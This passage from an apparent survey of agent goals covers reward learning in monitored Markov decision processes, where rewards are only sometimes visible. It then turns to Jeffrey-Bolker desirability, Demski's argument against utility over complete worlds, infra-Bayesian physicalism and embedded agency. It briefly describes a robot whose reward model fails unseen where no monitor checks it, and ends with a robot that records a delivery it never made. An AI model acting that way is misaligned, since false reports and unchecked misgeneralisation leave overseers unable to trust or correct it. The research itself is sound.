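If some reward never becomes visible, the agent may be unable to learn an optimal policy. For this case, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider all the problems that differ from the real one only in rewards the agent can never see, and choose the best policy for the worst of them. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake, up leads to gold, and left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. The agent therefore assumes that left leads to a snake, and goes up to the gold.

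An agent that was pessimistic from the start would never try the actions whose rewards are merely hard to see. Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, it assumes the lowest possible reward for anything it has never seen rewarded. In an "observe" episode, it looks for those missing rewards. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it uses

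1 − e^(−β/n)

as an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. With β = 3, the estimate is 0.26 after 10 failures and 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored process. With high probability, the learned policy is noticeably worse than the best worst-case policy on a number of steps at most proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time makes this bound 20 times as large as one that always works. Their algorithm beat Directed-E², the previous best method, on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the rest. When the researchers gave the algorithm a model of the 5% monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer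 steps.

In the main test of permanently hidden rewards, the hidden cells had the lowest reward, −10, so the pessimistic assumption was true. If the cells had contained treasure, this assumption would have reduced the agent's reward. By the same rule, Alice would assume the worst possible outcome for a donation whose effect she could never check, and would keep her money. An agent that used the expected reward ER could still donate.

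### Generalising from watched to unwatched cases

Alice could instead rely on what she knows about similar donations. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tests this idea with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot's reward is +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is unsolvable by the earlier definitions, since nothing rules out that plants on the right should stay dry. But when a neural network learned the reward model from the left half, the robot watered plants almost equally well in both halves. The model's average squared error on the right was 1.004 times its error on the left.

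They then put cacti in the right half, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different. The ratio of the two errors rose above two billion, mainly because the error on the left was almost zero. Rewards in this task lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error on the right can't be much more than 4. A designer who checked the model only where rewards were visible would have found nothing wrong with it.

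Their remedy is to train 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions are similar for familiar plants but can differ for unfamiliar ones. While learning its policy, the robot repeatedly draws ten models and improves its average performance under the five where it does worst, or under the single worst one. For this test, the left half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. A robot with a single reward model watered one new kind 4.01 times per episode on average, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16–30% more often. Nothing the robots had seen showed whether the new plants needed water, so if they did, the cautious robots would have left many of them dry.

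## Whether utility needs complete world states

The goal functions described so far take complete descriptions as input, such as the states of a model, whole histories or instrumental states. Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent doesn't need complete descriptions and can assign values directly to statements such as "there is a sandwich in the room", without having a value for every way the rest of the world could be.

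### Three premises

Demski calls the view he rejects "reductive utility". It combines three premises:

- There is a lowest level of description. The world consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and a complete list of facts about that stuff settles everything else. Each such list is a possible world.
- The agent's beliefs and preferences are about these worlds, and a utility function U gives each one a number. If people value beauty, U has to contain a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks.
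- Utility is computable. Some program takes a world, written as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, together with a margin of error, prints the utility to within that margin and stops.

A model state, as used in earlier sections, specifies less than a complete world state, since it can leave out details such as the colour of the floor. In Demski's terms, it is an event, which covers many possible worlds.

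Demski thinks the third premise excludes more than people expect, though it may seem harmless because an agent has to use its utility function in calculations. In a later comment, he says he made the view somewhat more extreme than necessary, and that his point about events is separate from his point about computability. One could therefore accept his case against complete worlds and still want utility to be computable.

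### A goal that depends on an endless future

In Demski's example, an agent can push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, however late, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each world as a string with one digit per day, where 1 marks the day of the push. Then 0001000… is worth 10 and 0000000… is worth −10.

No program can compute this function, even roughly. Given the endless string of zeros, a program accurate to within 1 would have to print a number between −11 and −9 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first million. If the next digit were a 1 instead, the program would read the same million zeros and print the same number, although the correct value would be 10. A program that reads more digits before stopping makes the same mistake when the first 1 comes after the digits it has read.

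A computable utility function can't jump like this. For any world and any margin of error, some finite part of the world must determine the utility to within that margin. The utility function in the button example would meet this condition if delay gradually reduced the value of pushing. If pushing on day t were worth 20/2ᵗ − 10, a program could compute the value to within 0.01 after reading ten zeros.

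Temporal logic goals that use "eventually" or "always" have the same problem as the button. If the future is endless, a utility function that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure is uncomputable in both cases. A deadline removes the problem, since a program can check a year of daily records by reading 365 digits.

A defender of reductive utility could say that the button goal is defective and that excluding it is an advantage. Demski acknowledges this reply, which also resolves some other paradoxes about infinite cases. He offers his alternative to those who think a person could reasonably have such a goal.

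### Savage's states, acts and outcomes

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, does not require complete physical worlds, but it does require very detailed outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage separates three kinds of things. States are features of the world outside the agent's control, outcomes are what the agent cares about, and an act is a function f from states to outcomes. Beliefs concern states and desires concern outcomes. The utility of an act is

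U(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)).

If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, those preferences determine the probabilities P uniquely, and the utility function u except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Two requirements of the theory conflict. An outcome must include everything that affects its value, so if lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome must be "lemonade in hot weather". But the agent must also have preferences among all acts, which are functions from states to outcomes. With two kinds of weather and a choice of lemonade or cocoa, there are four outcomes and 4² = 16 acts. Twelve of these are contradictory, such as an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

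Savage's theory also works only if the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Someone deciding whether to smoke cannot use "I live to 80" as a state, because smoking changes its probability. She has to use something like how her body would react to smoke.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, object that Savage's framework is a poor fit for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent should be able to have beliefs about what it will do, but the framework assigns no probabilities to its acts. The agent should also not have to rank acts it considers impossible, such as deciding by a coin toss whether there is a nuclear attack.

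### Desirability and probability of propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem in the 1960s, uses only propositions. "It is raining", "there is a sandwich in the room" and "I deliver the sandwich" are all propositions, and each has both a probability and a desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, their desirabilities must satisfy

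Des(A or B) = (P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose the room contains a sandwich with probability 0.3, an apple with probability 0.1 and otherwise no food, and that these have desirabilities 10, 6 and 2. Then "there is food in the room" has desirability

(0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4 = 9.

The result lies between 6 and 10 because the proposition is true only if the food is a sandwich or an apple. It is closer to 10 because the sandwich is more likely. An agent that gave "food" a desirability of 12 would be incoherent, since it would value food more than either the sandwich or the apple.

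The calculation does not require the agent to know what kind of sandwich it is. If the agent later distinguishes cheese, with probability 0.2, from ham, with probability 0.1, their desirabilities must average to 10 when weighted by probability. For example, they could be 11 and 8. The agent can keep splitting propositions without ever reaching a complete world. Bolker's theorem even requires that every proposition can be split further, for instance by how some coin would land, so no proposition describes a complete world. Reductive utility derives the values of events from the values of worlds, whereas this approach only requires the values of events to be consistent with one another.

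Acts are propositions too, and the agent evaluates them by the same rule, using probabilities conditional on the act. If a delivery succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the room without food, its desirability is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, as in the earlier calculation with a utility function over states. The smoker can now ask how likely she is to reach 80 if she smokes. The agent also no longer has to rank contradictory acts, because it ranks only propositions that it considers possible.

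However, an agent's preferences reveal less about it in this theory than in Savage's. The last two columns of the table contain different probabilities and desirabilities for the same agent:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Other probability | Other desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 0.3 | 10 | 0.456 | 6.58 |
| Apple | 0.1 | 6 | 0.112 | 5.36 |
| Food of either kind | 0.4 | 9 | 0.568 | 6.34 |
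| No food | 0.6 | 2 | 0.432 | 2.78 |

To get the second version, we multiply each probability by 0.1 · Des + 0.52 and divide each desirability by the same factor. Both versions obey the averaging rule and rank all propositions in the same order, so an agent that chooses the most desirable act would make the same choices under either. Yet food in the room is improbable in one version and probable in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be a main reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is correct here, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to fix a person's beliefs. Anyone who wants to infer a machine's goal from its choices would then need separate evidence about what it believes.

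### The button again

An agent of Jeffrey's kind can evaluate the button without computing the utility of a whole world. It needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it revises as the days pass. Suppose it begins with probability 1/2 of never pushing and probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ of pushing on day t. After n days without a push, the probability that it will still do so is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the desirability of its situation is

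20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10.

This is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day and −7.8 after three. Pushing the button today has desirability 10, so the agent pushes it immediately.

If the push becomes slightly more valuable with each day of delay, like the button in the previous section, the agent may keep expecting to push tomorrow, wait forever and end up with −10. Demski's preferred version of his view uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones not yet proved or refuted. The method revises these probabilities so that they do not become too easy to exploit with a series of bets. It does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether the agent will procrastinate forever, so an agent that uses it could keep waiting. Demski regards the agent's beliefs as coherent but says that its builders might strongly object to its behaviour, and he leaves open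 how they could correct it.

### Kosoy's reply

In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that preferences should not have to refer to microscopic physics, because if they did, better physics would cause an ontological crisis. But she thinks Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well.

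If an agent already has a value for every combination of propositions, then after it learns E, the new desirability of A is just the old desirability of "A and E". An agent that replaces its world model has no such values for the new propositions. If it learns about neutrons, it has to form the proposition "this diamond consists of carbon-14" and give it a desirability. The averaging rule requires the values for carbon-14 diamonds and other diamonds to average to the old value for diamonds, but many pairs of values satisfy it.

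Kosoy also doubts that desirabilities are computable as often as Demski's example suggests. Suppose that someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if and only if that program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of any finite record of pushes by running programs for as many steps as the record has days. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program eventually halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision. The agent therefore cannot compute the desirability of its own situation. Kosoy adds that it is unclear whether we need uncomputable utility functions at all, when researchers do not yet fully understand the computable ones.

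### Utility over computations

Kosoy's own answer keeps the utility function but changes its input. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), she and Alexander Appel let the agent's hypotheses describe the physical world in different terms. One hypothesis might use atoms and another quantum fields. Utility cannot be a function of the physical states, because these differ between hypotheses. It is instead a function of which computations the universe runs and what their results are. (Kosoy and Appel write it as a loss, which the agent minimises.)

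"Runs" has a broad meaning here. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, which the universe runs if anyone enters it into a working calculator, works it out mentally or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. A person's experience also counts as a computation, which the universe runs when that person's brain goes through it.

Suppose there are only two programs, p and q, and each outputs 0 or 1. An agent that doesn't know the outputs has to consider four possibilities, writing p's output first: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose also that the history of the physical world is consistent only with 10 and 11. That history must then depend on p's output but not on q's, so the universe runs p and does not run q. The utility function takes as input the set of possibilities consistent with the physical history, here {10, 11}, together with the possibility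 that is correct.

A mathematical operation called the bridge transform derives these sets from the agent's beliefs about physics and programs. Suppose the agent believes a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The transform then assigns a probability of at least 0.7 to the universe running the program. The remaining 0.3 is common to both cases (0.2 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off), so it could occur without the program running.

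To give an agent the goal of making diamonds, its designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define a diamond, such as classical physics. A history described by that theory counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. If the agent later learns that the universe follows quantum physics, the diamonds still count as long as quantum processes run that computation. Kosoy and Appel leave open what to do if the chosen theory involves chance. They suggest that we could define human values in a similar way, using a theory of people implicit in our brains.

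Another advantage, Ogren points out, is that two agents with different sensors and actions can have the same utility function, because its domain does not depend on either. Unlike the instrumental reward functions of the previous section, a utility function can also depend on things that no test would reveal.

But designers still have to write the theory of people, or find it in someone's brain. They also have to decide whether they care about computations. The definition seems to imply that an exact computer simulation of a diamond counts as much as a real diamond. A sandwich robot with a goal of this form would gain nothing from a printed picture of a sandwich, but it could succeed by running a detailed enough simulation of a room containing one, even though nobody could eat the simulated sandwich.

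There may also be no objective fact about which computations a physical system runs. In the theory, any mathematical fact assumed in a hypothesis automatically counts as one that the universe computes. Kosoy and Appel suggest that rational agents who know enough about each other may have to agree about which computations run, but have not proved it.

### Why more computation had to be better

The most common objection to the original theory concerns its *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make the world worse. Suppose an agent can experience only a red room, which it hates, and a green room, which it likes. One would expect utilities of −5 for red alone, 5 for green alone and 0 for no experience. These utilities violate the principle, because red alone must be at least as good as nothing. The principle also implies that the destruction of the universe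 is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, disconnected world never does harm. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

The principle arises because an agent using the bridge transform can show that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, since a closer look at small-scale structure might reveal the program. The agent also considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each plan by the worst of them. Kosoy says this "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory is essential. With a single distribution, the transform would imply that the universe runs more or less every program.

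The post *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the result with a choice between preventing torture and getting ice cream. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes that the quarks already contain a great deal of torture but no ice cream. If further copies of the same experience matter little, preventing one case of torture achieves almost nothing, while getting ice cream is an improvement. According to the post, counting every copy in full could avoid this conclusion, but the post still describes the problem as a sign of "a serious weakness of infra-Bayesianism".

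Kosoy and Appel expected the practical damage to be limited, because an AI system that learned a person's goal in this form would mainly go wrong when choosing between destroying everything and something even worse. They considered several responses, including the possibilities that people do not reason as the theory describes and that we should accept the principle.

Ogren presents new definitions, which he credits to Kosoy, that remove the principle. The new bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the evidence allows, and what follows from them. It can therefore rule out that a program is running. However, extra information can now add possibilities as well as remove them. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output or its connection to physics. The new transform implies that there is no connection, so the universe does not run the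 program. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run the program, a possibility previously excluded. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap, since there is still no proof that such agents can learn to do well.

### An agent inside the world it evaluates

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he observes only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it.

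A complete description of Emmy's world would have to include the contents of her memory and everything outside it, so in general it can't fit in that memory. A utility function over complete worlds may still represent her preferences, just as people can have beliefs about numbers too long to write down. But she can't choose a plan by writing out the worlds it might lead to and applying the function to each. Demski and Garrabrant point out that learning becomes harder too. The usual method starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules some out, and its guarantees assume that the true world is in the collection.

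Unlimited computing power does not fully solve this. AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world containing a second AIXI (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove that such failures occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions together with its observations.

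An agent may also care about its own mental states. *Values* gives the example of pain, which people have preferences about. An agent with a goal like this needs a world model that includes itself. Jeffrey's framework allows for this, since "I will be in pain" and "I will deliver the sandwich" are propositions like any other.

Including the agent's own actions creates a new difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 and a $10 note. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5. To evaluate the alternative, it must calculate probabilities conditional on taking the $10, which requires dividing by zero. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of "I take the $10" is then undefined, because the agent considers it impossible.

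An agent that relies on proofs can choose the worse option. Suppose it searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", and takes the $5 if it finds one. If a proof exists, the agent takes the $5, and both halves of the statement are true. The second half is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement does have a proof, so given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

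A little uncertainty avoids the division by zero but may not give sensible values. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines itself damaged and expects a bad result, even if the right-hand path is better. The agent needs to know what would happen if it went right for good reasons, but its probabilities for what actually happens do not contain this information. Herrmann and colleagues note that Jeffrey's framework is compatible with different rules for choosing, including causal decision theory, which treats an act as an intervention. Herrmann thinks the framework also needs a better account of how an agent comes to see something as under its control.

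Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats the agent as a program that the universe may run on some inputs and not others. The utility function may refer to that program, so "my happiness" and "Alice's happiness" can be different goals. When Kosoy and Appel evaluate a possible policy, they hold the agent responsible only for decisions that follow from real memories, because an agent that can't trust its memories can't learn from them. Ogren likewise says that formal guarantees would need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. A robot that had recorded a delivery it never made would violate that assumption.
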